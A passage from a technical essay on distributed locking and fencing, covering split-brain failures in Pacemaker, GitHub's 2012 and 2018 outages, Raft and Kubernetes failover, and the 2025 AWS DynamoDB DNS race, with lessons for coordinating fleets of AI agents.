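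Pacemaker can also choose the delay at random, which makes a double shutdown less likely but leaves to chance which node survives. It can instead delay the shutdown order against the node running the more important services. None of these settings accounts for which node users can still reach.

The losing node may also reboot, fail to reach its partner, fence it and take over. The partner then reboots and does the same, a cycle Alteeve calls a fence loop. The `wait_for_all` setting prevents this by blocking a node that has just started from acting until it has been in contact with all the others. If bob reboots and alice then fails before the two have made contact, bob stays idle even though it is healthy.

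A third vote, from either a third server or a small outside service that only votes, addresses the cause. If alice loses contact with both bob and the third voter, those two have a majority and may fence alice, but alice may not fence bob. The outcome then depends on which machines can reach each other, not on which fencing order arrives first. The mailing-list user added an ordinary PC as a third node and found that the cluster behaved correctly in every failure the team tried. Red Hat considers delays unnecessary in larger clusters for the same reason, although an administrator can bring the race back by setting Pacemaker to ignore quorum.

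A confirmed shutdown can also take the place of the missing vote. In a two-node version of OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running applications, the surviving node switches off its partner through the partner's management controller. The survivor then reconfigures etcd, which normally needs a majority, as a cluster of one. This is safe because the partner's copy of etcd has certainly stopped. The two nodes wait different lengths of time before fencing so that they don't switch each other off simultaneously.

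### December 2012: both file servers off

In 2012, GitHub stored software developers' code on pairs of servers. One server in each pair was active, and the other, the standby, received a copy of every change. The servers ran the cluster software Pacemaker, and a standby was supposed to cut its partner's power before taking over. GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) describes an outage on 22 December, which happened while engineers were dealing with a faulty software update on the network's central switches.

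These switches also worked in pairs. If one stopped sending messages and the link between them went down, the other treated it as dead and took over smoothly. If the messages stopped but the link stayed up, the other couldn't safely take over, so it began to work as a standalone switch. That afternoon the switch vendor's staff deliberately killed a program on one switch to collect diagnostic data. That program would also have reset the link, so the link stayed up too long. The other switch went standalone, and the network had to rearrange itself, which blocked traffic between the switches connected to the servers for about 90 seconds. Kleppmann cites this incident for its delayed packets.

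Ninety seconds was longer than the file servers' timeouts, so many servers sent orders to switch off their partners and tried to take over. The same network fault stopped some of those orders from arriving. When the network recovered, both servers in some pairs were trying to run as the active one, and they switched each other off.

GitHub couldn't simply turn all the servers back on, because the one that had been active in each pair had the latest files and had to become active again. Engineers could usually identify it from central logs. Where those were inconclusive, they started one server without its file service and read the logs on its disk. They kept the whole site offline until every pair was working, which took more than five hours.

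The file servers were healthy when the network froze, but their fencing turned a 90-second interruption into an outage of several hours. Two of the weaknesses described above contributed. The commands to cut power depended on the network whose failure had triggered them, and GitHub mentions neither a third vote nor a delay to decide which server survived. However, the fencing was meant to prevent damage to files, and GitHub doesn't mention any in its account.

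GitHub said that the servers' reliance on the network for cluster messages was a known problem, which it was working on with its hosting provider. It also decided to disable automatic failover before any change to the network switches, however small. That would have prevented this outage, but it does not protect against a switch failing without warning.

### October 2018: two sets of writes

The second outage involved databases that stored data such as comments and user accounts, but not the code, which was kept elsewhere. Each database had one primary server, which took all the writes, and many replicas, which received copies of the data and answered most of the reads. If a primary failed, a program called Orchestrator replaced it. GitHub ran Orchestrator at several sites and used Raft to let a majority decide.

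According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), replacing failing optical equipment disconnected the company's main US East Coast data centre from its East Coast network hub at 22:52 UTC. Engineers restored the connection after 43 seconds, but by then the Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast had formed a majority and begun to promote database servers on the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately sent their writes to the new primaries.

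The old primaries had accepted several seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast. One of the busiest databases had 954 such writes. Each coast now had writes that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back.

| Time (UTC) | Since the break | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22:52 | 0:00 | The link fails for 43 seconds and Orchestrator starts promoting West Coast servers |
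| 23:02 | 0:10 | Engineers find many databases in an unexpected arrangement |
| 23:19 | 0:27 | GitHub pauses website builds and automatic notifications to other companies' software |
| 00:05 | 1:13 | Engineers start planning to rebuild databases from backups |
| 06:51 | 7:59 | Several East Coast databases are restored and copying new data from the West |
| 11:12 | 12:20 | All primaries are back on the East Coast, but dozens of replicas are hours behind |
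| 16:24 | 17:32 | The replicas have caught up and the original arrangement is back |
| 23:03 | 24:11 | GitHub finishes the backlog and declares the service healthy |

When engineers began planning the return to the East Coast, the West Coast had already taken nearly 40 minutes of writes, and going straight back would have put those at risk. Staying on the West Coast made the site unusable for many people, because applications on the East Coast had to send most of their database calls across the country, but GitHub accepted this to protect the data. The extra writes on the East Coast also prevented its servers from receiving new data from the West. Engineers therefore had to restore databases of up to several terabytes from backups and then copy over the changes made since.

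Clearing the backlog caused a smaller loss. More than five million notifications had piled up, and before anybody noticed, the system had dropped about 200,000 of them because they had expired.

The majority vote had worked, since it produced a single decision on where the primaries should be. But GitHub describes no step that stopped the old primaries before Orchestrator promoted new ones. Fencing them first would have kept them from accepting more writes, though it wouldn't have recovered writes they had already accepted but not yet copied. To avoid losing those, either a primary must wait until another site has a copy before it confirms a write, or its successor must fetch the missing writes before it starts.

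Fencing would also have been difficult, because the command had to reach a data centre that was cut off. A cluster that kept retrying for Pacemaker's default of 60 seconds might have got through just after the link returned and switched off healthy servers, as happened in 2012. Waiting a minute before promoting a new primary would have avoided this outage, but it would have added a minute without writes to every real primary failure.

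In 2012 GitHub had to find out which server in each pair to start, and could then continue from one set of files. In 2018 much of the site kept running, but staff had to decide what to do with individual writes. They saved the database logs and sorted the stranded writes into those that software could merge and those that required contacting the user. Some users had already repeated their actions, so merging the original writes could have created duplicates. GitHub said that no user data was ultimately lost, but it was still sorting the writes when it published its account nine days after the break.

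GitHub's first planned fix was to stop Orchestrator from promoting a primary in another region. Failover within a region would remain automatic, but Orchestrator would no longer move the primaries to the West Coast by itself if the East Coast data centre became unreachable again.

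## Kubernetes: a majority-held record and a node that nobody can reach

Kubernetes is software that runs programs on a fleet of machines. An administrator specifies which programs should run and how many copies of each, and Kubernetes places the copies on machines and replaces any that fail. The announcement of the current version, 1.37, describes Kubernetes as becoming the de facto standard for managing AI and machine-learning work at scale (Kubernetes, 2026). Many organisations also run their AI agents on Kubernetes, because an agent's harness is an ordinary program.

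Kubernetes runs programs in groups of one or more, called Pods, and places each Pod on a machine, called a node. A program called the kubelet starts and stops the Pods on each node and reports to the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that makes the decisions. The control plane keeps its records, including which node each Pod belongs on, in etcd, the data store whose locks Jepsen tested.

If the node running agent A's harness goes silent, the control plane must decide whether to start a replacement elsewhere. etcd ensures there is only one record of what should be running, but that record doesn't show what the silent node is doing.

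### How a majority changes leaders

etcd usually runs as three or five members on separate machines, each with a full copy of the records. Every change needs a quorum, which here means a majority, so three members out of five. Any two majorities of the same group have at least one member in common, so the two sides of a broken network can't both have one. Five members can lose two and keep working. Four can lose only one, because they also need three votes, which is no better than a group of three.

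The members follow Raft, a consensus algorithm designed to be easier to learn than the older Paxos (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014, *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*). One member is the leader and handles all changes. Raft numbers its periods of leadership, called terms, and each term has at most one leader. The term is therefore an epoch, a number that rises each time the holder changes.

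An election works as follows:

1. A member that hears nothing from the leader for a randomly chosen time raises the term by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
2. Each member votes for at most one candidate in a term. It refuses any candidate whose log of changes is behind its own.
3. A candidate with votes from a majority becomes leader and starts sending heartbeats.

To make a change, the leader adds it to its log and sends it to the other members. Once a majority has stored it, the leader can commit it, making it final, and then confirm it to the client. Every message includes the sender's term. Members reject messages from an earlier term, and a leader that learns of a later term steps down at once.

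A new leader keeps every change that its predecessor committed. A majority stored each of those changes and a majority elected the new leader, so at least one member did both. That member would not have voted for a candidate that lacked the change. However, the new leader can't immediately tell which of the last entries in its log were committed. MIT's *raft2 faq*, from a course on distributed systems, explains that the leader therefore tries to commit an empty entry. If this succeeds, everything before that entry is committed too.

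### Five members split two and three

Suppose etcd has five members, M1 to M5, and M1 is the leader in term 7. The record lists agent A as the holder of the lock on the customer table. Then a network failure separates M1 and M2 from the other three.

| Step | M1 and M2 | M3, M4 and M5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 continues as leader in term 7. | Heartbeats from M1 stop arriving. |
| 2 | A asks M1 to renew its lock. M1 and M2 store the change, but two copies out of five are not enough to commit it. | M3 starts term 8 and wins all three votes. |
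| 3 | A is still waiting for a reply. | A's lock expires. B asks M3 for it, all three members store the change, and M3 commits it. |
| 4 | The link returns and M1 receives a message with term 8. It steps down, and M1 and M2 replace A's renewal with the changes from M3. | M3 remains the leader. |

M1 could have stayed cut off for a week without committing anything. Unlike a lease, this protection doesn't depend on a clock.

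A's request in step 2 is an in-flight effect. It failed in the table, but suppose M1's message had reached M3 just before the break, and hadn't reached M4 or M5. M3 would then refuse to vote for either of them because their logs were behind its own, so only M3 could win the election. Once M3 had committed its empty entry, A's renewal would be committed too. A would have received no confirmation, so it would have to ask again to find out whether the renewal had succeeded.

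### Out-of-date reads and outside services

M1 can't change the record during the break, but it may still return wrong information. Suppose A queries M1 after step 3 to find out who holds the lock. M1's copy lists A, but M3 has already committed B as the holder. If M1 answers from its copy, A keeps working on the table.

To prevent this, a leader can note the number of the latest committed change before it answers, then exchange heartbeats with a majority to confirm that it is still the leader. It must also wait until it has applied every change up to that number to its own copy. *CD-Raft* (2026) illustrates the wait with a leader that has committed four changes but applied none. If it answered immediately, it would return 0 for a value that is now 2. In the example above, M1 can't reach a majority, so it would give no answer.

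The check delays reads, and some databases handle it differently. *LeaseGuard* (2025), a Raft database paper unrelated to the AI-agent system of the same name, describes MongoDB's method. For each read that must be current, the leader writes an empty entry to its log and waits for a majority to store it.

A leader can avoid the messages if it holds a lease. *Bodega* (2025) describes how every member grants a lease to the latest leader it knows of, after cancelling any earlier one. A leader that holds leases from a majority can answer from its own copy, because no other leader can have committed anything newer. But leases bring back the dependence on timing. According to *LeaseGuard*, lease implementations in Raft systems often have bugs, and etcd's Raft code allows out-of-date reads because it miscalculates the timeouts. Most Raft systems do without leases. In earlier designs, a new leader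 also had to wait for the old leader's lease to expire.

Raft doesn't control calls to other services. A command that A sends straight to the production database doesn't pass through etcd, so B's entry in the record can't stop it. A Raft leader that calls outside services itself has the same problem. If M1 belonged to a payment system and paid a supplier during the break, M3, as the new leader, might send the same payment again.

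The system could require its leader to commit each payment to the log before sending it. M1 then couldn't start a new payment during the break. But it might have committed one before the break, paused, and sent it only after M3 had taken over and paid. To close this gap, the payment service would have to check whether the sender has been replaced. M1 could send its term, 7, as a fencing token, and the service would reject it if it had already received term 8.

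### The CAP trade-off

The CAP (consistency, availability, partition tolerance) theorem describes what etcd gives up during the break. It states that a system can't guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition. Consistency here means that every read returns the latest completed write, as if there were only one copy of the data. Availability means that every request to a working member gets an answer.

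Suppose a client can reach only M2 and queries it for the lock holder. M2 is working normally, but it can't check what M3 has committed, so an answer from its own copy may be wrong. Under Raft, M2 gives no answer, and the client goes unserved even though it has reached a working member. Clients that can reach M3 only have to wait for the election.

GitHub's East Coast databases did the opposite in 2018, when they continued to accept writes while cut off.

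For a lock, no answer is usually better than a wrong one. When an old answer would do little harm, clients can choose a faster read from a single etcd member.

A worse break could split the members into groups of two, two and one, none of which would have a majority. The control plane could not then record new decisions, though Pods already running would continue.

### When a node stops reporting

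Now suppose that etcd is healthy but the node running A's harness stops reporting. The kubelet normally renews a record in the control plane every ten seconds. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, the control plane marks the node's condition as Unknown after 50 seconds without a report. It also adds a taint, which keeps new Pods off the node and can lead to the removal of those already there. These are the defaults in version 1.36.

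According to Kubernetes' *Nodes* documentation for version 1.37, the control plane waits a further five minutes before it first asks for the node's Pods to be removed, so the request comes almost six minutes after the last report. But only the kubelet on the silent node can stop A, and it may not receive the request. The record then lists A's Pod as "Terminating", while A may still be connected to its model provider and the production database.

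Kubernetes limits these removals in case the fault lies in the network, a safeguard that GitHub's file servers lacked in 2012. It normally starts removing programs from at most one node every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone (a separate part of a cloud provider's region) are unhealthy, it slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer. If a whole zone fails while others are healthy, it keeps to the normal rate, because the programs can move to the healthy zones. If every node in every zone looks unhealthy, it assumes that its own connection is at fault and removes nothing.

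### Why a StatefulSet waits

For many programs, an extra copy does no harm. If one of ten identical web servers goes silent, Kubernetes starts another, even though the old one may still be working.

A StatefulSet can run programs that aren't interchangeable. It gives each Pod a fixed name, such as web-0, and its own storage, and the Pod keeps both when it moves to another node (Kubernetes, *StatefulSets*). Suppose A's harness runs in a StatefulSet as agent-0. Kubernetes guarantees that at most one Pod with a given identity will be running at any time (*Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, version 1.37 documentation).

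The promise relies on the name. While the record still contains the old agent-0, Kubernetes can't create another Pod with that name. The entry works like a lock that never expires, and there are only three ways to remove it from an unreachable node:

- The kubelet starts responding again, kills the Pod and removes the entry.
- A person or the control plane deletes the record of the whole node.
- A person forces the deletion of the Pod.

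The kubelet's report is good evidence because it comes from the machine itself after the Pod has stopped. Deleting the node's record is only as safe as the evidence for doing it. In a cloud, the control plane checks with the provider whether the virtual machine still exists and deletes the record only if it doesn't, so the node's isolation is confirmed first. A person should delete the record only after confirming that the node is dead. If the network has failed, the documentation advises repairing it or waiting.

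Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns*, in the documentation for version 1.36, says that if the machine never comes back, the Pod stays in the terminating state forever. Like Raft, Kubernetes gives up availability here.

### What forced deletion asserts

An administrator who can't wait can enter this command:

`kubectl delete pods agent-0 --grace-period=0 --force`

Kubernetes then frees the name without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the Pod has stopped. The StatefulSet can create a new agent-0 on another node while the old one is still running.

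The Kubernetes documentation says that a person who forces deletion is asserting that the Pod "will never again make contact with other Pods in the StatefulSet". Kubernetes doesn't check this, so the administrator takes responsibility for the claim, as with the command that tells Pacemaker a silent server is off. If the claim is wrong, two Pods with the same identity may be active at once, which can cause data loss, for example through a split brain in a group that decides by majority.

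Even if the assertion is true and the old agent-0 never contacts another Pod in its set again, it might still send commands to the production database or a payment provider. Before forcing deletion, an administrator therefore needs to know that the old agent can't reach any resource its replacement will use.

### The out-of-service mark

A replacement Pod also needs the old Pod's storage. Kubernetes attaches a storage volume to a node before a Pod there uses it, and normally detaches it only after the node has finished with it. A node that has lost power can't report that it has finished, so the volume stays attached and the new Pod may not be able to use it.

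Since version 1.28, Kubernetes has had a stable feature for this, the out-of-service taint. The documentation for version 1.36 gives this procedure:

1. Someone checks that the node is shut down or powered off. A node that is in the middle of restarting doesn't count.
2. That person adds the out-of-service taint to the node.
3. Kubernetes forcibly deletes the node's Pods, except any whose settings tolerate the taint, and immediately detaches their volumes.
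4. The StatefulSet creates agent-0 on another node, with its old name and storage.
5. Once the Pods have moved and the old node has recovered, the person removes the taint.

Kubernetes still force-deletes the Pods, but someone is meant to confirm that the node is off before adding the out-of-service taint that triggers the deletion. The taint doesn't shut the node down. If someone adds it to a running node, Kubernetes deletes the Pods from the record in the same way, which may corrupt data.

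Kubernetes (2022) allows administrators to automate the taint if a program can determine that the node is shut down and is no longer reading from or writing to the storage. Dell Technologies' *Kubernetes Node Non-Graceful Shutdown and Remediation* instead describes an add-on for the company's own storage that blocks the failed node's access, detaches its volumes and then forces the deletion. This protects the storage even if the node is still running, but it doesn't block an agent's calls to other services.

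Kubernetes also has a default that doesn't wait for such evidence. If a Pod still hasn't been deleted after six minutes of trying, and its node is unhealthy at that point, Kubernetes detaches the volumes by force. A program still using a volume may then corrupt the data on it. By Kubernetes's own account, this breaks the storage standard it otherwise follows, which requires the node to finish with a volume before it is detached.

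So the StatefulSet protects the name until there is evidence or a person explicitly decides to release it, but a timeout can release the storage. Administrators can turn the timeout off, but then they have to use the out-of-service procedure to recover volumes from an unhealthy node. Turning it off seems better for data that an organisation can't easily rebuild, as long as somebody is available to check the machine.

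### The warning in the leader-election library

Some programs run as several copies, with one as leader and the rest on standby. Kubernetes runs parts of its control plane this way, and other developers can do the same with client-go, its library for Go programs. The copies share a lease, a record in the control plane that contains the leader's name and the time it last renewed the lease.

If two standby copies try to take an expired lease at the same moment, only one succeeds. Each update includes the version number of the record it is based on, and the control plane rejects the update if that version is out of date. This is a form of compare-and-set. *Trying to understand Lease Lock*, a thread on the Kubernetes forum, works through this case with two Pods.

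The record therefore never names two leaders, but two copies may still act as leader. Kubernetes' *package leaderelection*, in the documentation for client-go version 0.33, warns that the library "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader". Kubernetes' *Coordinated Leader Election*, in the documentation for version 1.36, says less carefully that only one instance performs control tasks at a time. That describes normal operation, but the library's warning is the safer guide to what can happen in a failure.

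By default, a leader that can't renew its lease gives up after 10 seconds, and a standby waits 15 seconds from the last renewal it observed. The library compares only times measured on its own machine, so the clocks don't need to agree on the time of day, but they must run at similar speeds. With these settings, one clock can run about one and a half times as fast as another, so each clock's speed can be off by up to 20% under the lease formula given earlier.

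This margin doesn't protect against a pause. If the leader pauses for 20 seconds just before sending a command to delete some files, a standby may have taken over by the time the old leader resumes. The library then notifies the old leader that its leadership has ended, but the notification runs separately from the program's other work, so the command may go out first. Version 1.37 introduces an early form of a feature that saves a running Pod and restores it later. This could cause the same failure, because a restored leader could resume with an old decision still waiting to be carried out.

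An orderly shutdown can go wrong too. An optional setting makes the leader release its lease as soon as it is told to stop, so a standby needn't wait 15 seconds. The library comes with a warning that developers must finish all the work the lease protects before they trigger the release, or two processes may act at once. For an AI agent, that work includes any script it has left running in the background.

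The lease record also counts how many times the leadership has changed. A developer could send this count to other services as a fencing token, but the count would have to carry over if somebody deleted and recreated the lease. Version numbers already give Kubernetes' own records some protection, provided the old leader's update includes the version it read, but they don't protect an outside server from a command to delete its files.

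## The AWS outage of October 2025: an old plan applied late

A program can carry out an out-of-date decision even while it properly holds the lock. On the night of 19 October 2025, this took down DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time to 2:20 pm the next day. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so the failure spread. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that the outage affected hundreds of apps and websites, including Slack, Zoom and Signal.

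### A planner and three workers

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numeric addresses. The addresses belong to load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and Amazon constantly changes how much traffic each one gets, so it has automated the DNS updates.

The automation has two parts. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each of DynamoDB's public names and the share of traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Amazon runs three Enactors, called workers below, in separate groups of data centres. They don't communicate with each other, and all three try to apply the latest plan, so updates continue if one fails.

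Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains an automatic transcript of a talk on the outage by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team. Howard explains that a worker first builds a complete new set of DNS records for a plan, then changes a single pointer so that the public name leads to the new set instead of the old one.

The workers use a lock to take turns. Howard says the system was meant to be safe without one, and that the team added it to make the system easier to reason about. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but these workers must be able to repair DynamoDB when it is down, so they keep theirs in Route 53. Each public name has its own lock, which is a record containing the holder's name and an expiry time.

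According to AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets*, Route 53 applies all the changes in a batch or none of them, and a request to delete a record must include the record's current values. A worker starts every batch by deleting the lock record, using the values it last saw, and recreating it with a new time. If another worker has taken the lock since, those values no longer match, so the deletion fails and Route 53 applies none of the batch. A worker that pauses and loses its lock therefore can't write when it resumes.

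### How the plan in use was deleted

Before a worker starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to the public names one by one. That night one worker, W1 in the table, repeatedly failed to get a lock and waited before each retry. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. The plan numbers are invented, and 110 and 145 come from Howard's talk.

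| Step | W1 (delayed) | W2 (faster) | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, which is in use. It is. | | 109 |
| 2 | Fails to get the lock, waits and tries again, several times. | Applies plan 145. | 145 |
| 3 | | Starts to clean up plans much older than 145. | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110. | | 110 |
| 5 | | Deletes plan 110 because of its age. | None |

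The public name now had no addresses. DNS didn't report an error to programs that looked it up, but returned an empty answer.

W1 relied on a check that had been correct at step 1 but was wrong by step 4. W2 assumed that old plans were not in use, which was also no longer true. It deletes old plans because every plan adds records, and Route 53 might otherwise run out of room for them. Howard says the team had considered that a worker might briefly put an older plan back, but not one as old as this.

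The lock worked as designed throughout. It even contributed to the outage, since W1 fell behind while waiting for it.

### Why the workers could not repair it

The Planner was still running, but none of the three workers could apply its next plan, which should have restored the addresses. Whenever a worker changes the main pointer, it also sets a second pointer to the plan previously in use, so that an operator can quickly go back to it. Both changes are in the same all-or-nothing batch. Because plan 110 had been deleted, the workers couldn't set the second pointer, so they couldn't change the main one either.

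*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this was the real bug and that the race only exposed it. Deleting the current plan's records by hand would have stopped the workers in the same way. The essay adds that copying an old pointer shouldn't require its target to exist, and criticizes Amazon for not explaining why its code failed at this. The criticism is fair about the length of the outage, because Howard himself says that DynamoDB would have recovered very quickly if the workers had kept going. But the race still deleted the addresses of a service in constant use, so even a short interruption would have affected many customers.

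Engineers had to repair the records by hand. Hundreds of alarms had gone off, and they needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The records had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the engineers further. Many of their repair tools also relied on an available worker to make the changes. The engineers first got some internal tools running again, then installed a working set of records at 2:25 am, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the addresses had disappeared. Some customers waited another 15 minutes because their systems had stored the empty answer.

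At 5:38 am the team finished switching off the DNS automation in every region, because the same race could have happened in any of them. The existing records stayed in place, and customers could still use them. Howard recommends designing systems so that people can freeze them like this.

### Checking the version in the same step as the write

Amazon says that it fixed the race but doesn't give the details. The following counterfactual is therefore analysis, not Amazon's finding.

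W1's check showed that plan 110 was newer than the plan in use at that moment. But there was no limit on how long W1 might take between the check and the write, so the result could be out of date by the time W1 wrote. This is called a check-then-act race.

The lock record already shows how to avoid it. Suppose that Route 53 also held a record with the number of the plan in use. Every batch would have to delete that record with the number the worker had last read, and create it again with the new plan's number. The trace would then have gone differently from step 4:

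1. W1 gets the lock and sends a batch that replaces 109 with 110 and changes the pointer.
2. The record says 145, so the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the whole batch.
3. W1 reads the record again, finds 145, and abandons plan 110.
4. W2 deletes plan 110, which nobody is using.

The third step matters as much as the second, because if W1 just replaced 109 with 145 in its request and resent it, the batch would succeed and the outage would still happen. W1 has to repeat the comparison each time it reads the number.

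If every worker follows this rule, the number of the plan in use can only rise. Once W2 has applied plan 145, it can safely delete much older plans, because none of them can come back into use. An operator who wanted to return to an old plan would have to reissue it under a new number.

A simpler change would also have worked, in which W1 repeated its check after getting the lock. Another worker could then have changed the plan before W1's write only by taking the lock, and if one had, Route 53 would have rejected W1's batch.

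A fencing token that counted changes of lock holder would not have helped. W1 had just acquired the lock at step 4, so its token would have been the highest. Holding the lock entitled W1 to write, but its plan was out of date, and only a check on the plan's own number could have revealed that.

In two outside models, the race occurs only if one worker can act between another worker's steps. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modeled a planner and two workers and used a program called Spin to check every possible order of their steps. Spin found an order in which one worker applies plan 4, the other then applies plan 3, and the first deletes plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps indivisible. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) adapts his model to another language, TLA+. In its first version, a worker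 received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted action, and no race could occur. The race appeared once these became three separate actions. Both models are based on Amazon's public description, and Younas says he had to make assumptions about the rest.

A check for each name is enough. Making a worker's whole job indivisible would be hard here because each public name has its own lock.

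After the outage, Amazon built its own TLA+ model. According to Kazuya's transcript, the model showed that the original design had been correct and that the code had drifted from it over the years. The team used Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to compare the model with the code that had been running on the night of the outage, and found the differences that had led to the race. Because the code had changed since the original design, a model made at the start wouldn't necessarily have prevented the outage. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the race too, because a test might run a million times without the steps happening in the wrong order.

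### Thousands of leases to renew at once

Restoring DynamoDB at 2:25 am ended only the first stage of the outage. The next two stages affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, and the load balancers that many customers put in front of those machines.

| Pacific time | Since the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | 0:00 | DynamoDB's public name loses its addresses |
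| 12:38 am | 0:50 | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 am | 2:37 | The addresses are back, and EC2 starts to renew its leases |
| 4:14 am | 4:26 | Engineers limit new work and start restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 am | 5:40 | All EC2 servers have leases again |
| 6:52 am | 7:04 | Monitoring detects the faulty health checks |
| 9:36 am | 9:48 | Engineers turn off automatic failover for the load balancers |
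| 10:36 am | 10:48 | Network settings reach new virtual machines at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | 14:02 | EC2 is fully back to normal |
| 2:09 pm | 14:21 | Engineers turn automatic failover on again |

A control system called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers that run EC2's virtual machines. Each of its managers holds a lease on every server it manages, and has to check the server's state every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed when DynamoDB became unreachable, and the leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours.

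The servers were healthy, and their existing virtual machines kept running. But EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, so customers who requested one got an insufficient-capacity error. This was a sound precaution, since a manager that has lost track of a server shouldn't change what runs on it. The problem was that too many leases needed renewing at once.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can block recovery. A manager needs leases on 30,000 servers, can process 100 attempts a second, and drops any attempt that takes longer than a minute. In the first minute it obtains 6,000 leases. The other 24,000 attempts time out, and the manager queues a new attempt for each. If it still has to process the old ones first, that takes four minutes. By then the new attempts have also timed out, and more have joined the queue. The manager stays busy but obtains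 no more leases, and the first 6,000 soon need renewing too.

AWS describes a similar failure, in which attempts to set up leases took so long that they timed out before finishing, further attempts joined the queue, and the managers entered "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies and succeeded by limiting incoming work and restarting selected managers, which emptied those managers' queues. The managers held all their leases again about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

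DynamoDB had a comparable failure on 20 September 2015. AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015) reports that, after a brief network disruption, the service that tells storage servers which data they are responsible for became overloaded. The problems lasted six to eight hours.

If the leases had been longer, more would have lasted through the 2 hours and 37 minutes, and fewer would have needed renewing at once. It also helps if managers spread out their attempts and discard expired ones, so that they work on attempts that can still succeed.

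### Health checks that removed working machines

Once EC2 could start virtual machines again, it had a backlog of network settings to send, and new machines couldn't communicate until theirs arrived. AWS's Network Load Balancer service put some of these machines into use before their settings arrived, and its health checks failed even where the load balancer and the machines behind it were working.

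A failed check removed a load-balancing machine or its targets from DNS, and the next successful check brought them back. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed further checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which takes a group of data centres out of a load balancer's DNS records. Customers saw connection errors if the remaining machines couldn't handle the traffic.

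The checks had treated a missing reply as a sign of a broken machine, and every mistaken removal left more work for the remaining machines. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic failover. All the healthy machines came back into use and the connection errors stopped. While failover was off, a real failure would not have triggered it, but at that point the false alarms were doing more damage.

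Replacing a suspected machine can be worse than removing it from DNS, because it destroys capacity that might have been usable. From 7:04 am the failed checks caused AWS to terminate machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, while EC2 still had trouble supplying new ones. Automation in Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but it couldn't get new machines and left databases unavailable. AWS restored the last of the databases at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

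One AWS safeguard failed because the faulty system kept responding. The customer support site could bypass an account system if it didn't respond successfully, but that night the system returned invalid answers. The site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers.

### What Amazon changed

Amazon had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October. It installed the fix in the first region by 24 October. By 28 October, the fix was in every region and the DNS automation was running again. Amazon also promised further protection against applying a wrong plan.

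For EC2, AWS announced tests of lease recovery and a limit, based on queue length, on incoming work in the systems that distribute network settings. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Kubernetes limits its removals for the same reason.

Howard says the team was still considering whether to send routine changes through a slow path and keep a fast one for emergencies. Most new plans came from changes in capacity or traffic that weren't urgent, and with fewer plans W1 would not have fallen so many versions behind. His objection is that a path used only in emergencies may not work when somebody needs it.

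### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents in a fleet also change shared state after delays of unknown length. Suppose an agent reads a settings file, waits 20 minutes for a person to approve its change, and then writes back the whole file. This erases any change another agent made in the meantime, even if each agent took the lock before writing.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, treats such races as a separate class of weakness and describes *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the first dedicated study of them in agents built on language models. *Mind the Gap* uses a test set of 66 tasks. In one of its defences, a language model reviews every pair of an agent's tools in advance and marks those that could form a check followed by a use. Software then watches the agent's calls for these pairs and can replace a pair with one combined tool, so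 the model no longer deliberates between the two steps. Together with rewritten prompts, these defences reduced the share of runs containing such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

That leaves two thirds of the flawed runs. Also, a combined tool that still sends the check and the write to the resource as separate requests shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because another agent can act between them. To close the gap, the resource has to check the version as part of the write, as Route 53 could have done for W1.

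The DNS workers had advantages that AI agents often lack. They all applied plans from one numbered series, so it was clear which plan should take effect, and discarding plan 110 would have lost nothing useful. Two agents that edit the same file usually have different jobs, and both edits may be needed. A version number can show that the file has changed, but not how to combine the edits. The workers also made all their changes through Route 53. Amazon could compare their fixed code with a model of every possible order of steps, whereas a language model's possible next actions are much harder to list in advance.

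Unlike the DNS workers, which could not have merged two plans, an agent whose write is rejected can reread the file and combine both changes. But it may instead copy the new version number into its old request and resend it, which would write the out-of-date content to the file.

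## Locks in teams of coding agents: Cursor, Anthropic and CoAgent

Programmers now run dozens or hundreds of AI agents on a single codebase. The obvious way to keep two agents from doing the same job is a shared list where each agent claims a task before starting it. This claim is a lock, and in some early designs the language models had to manage the locks themselves.

### Twenty agents and one file

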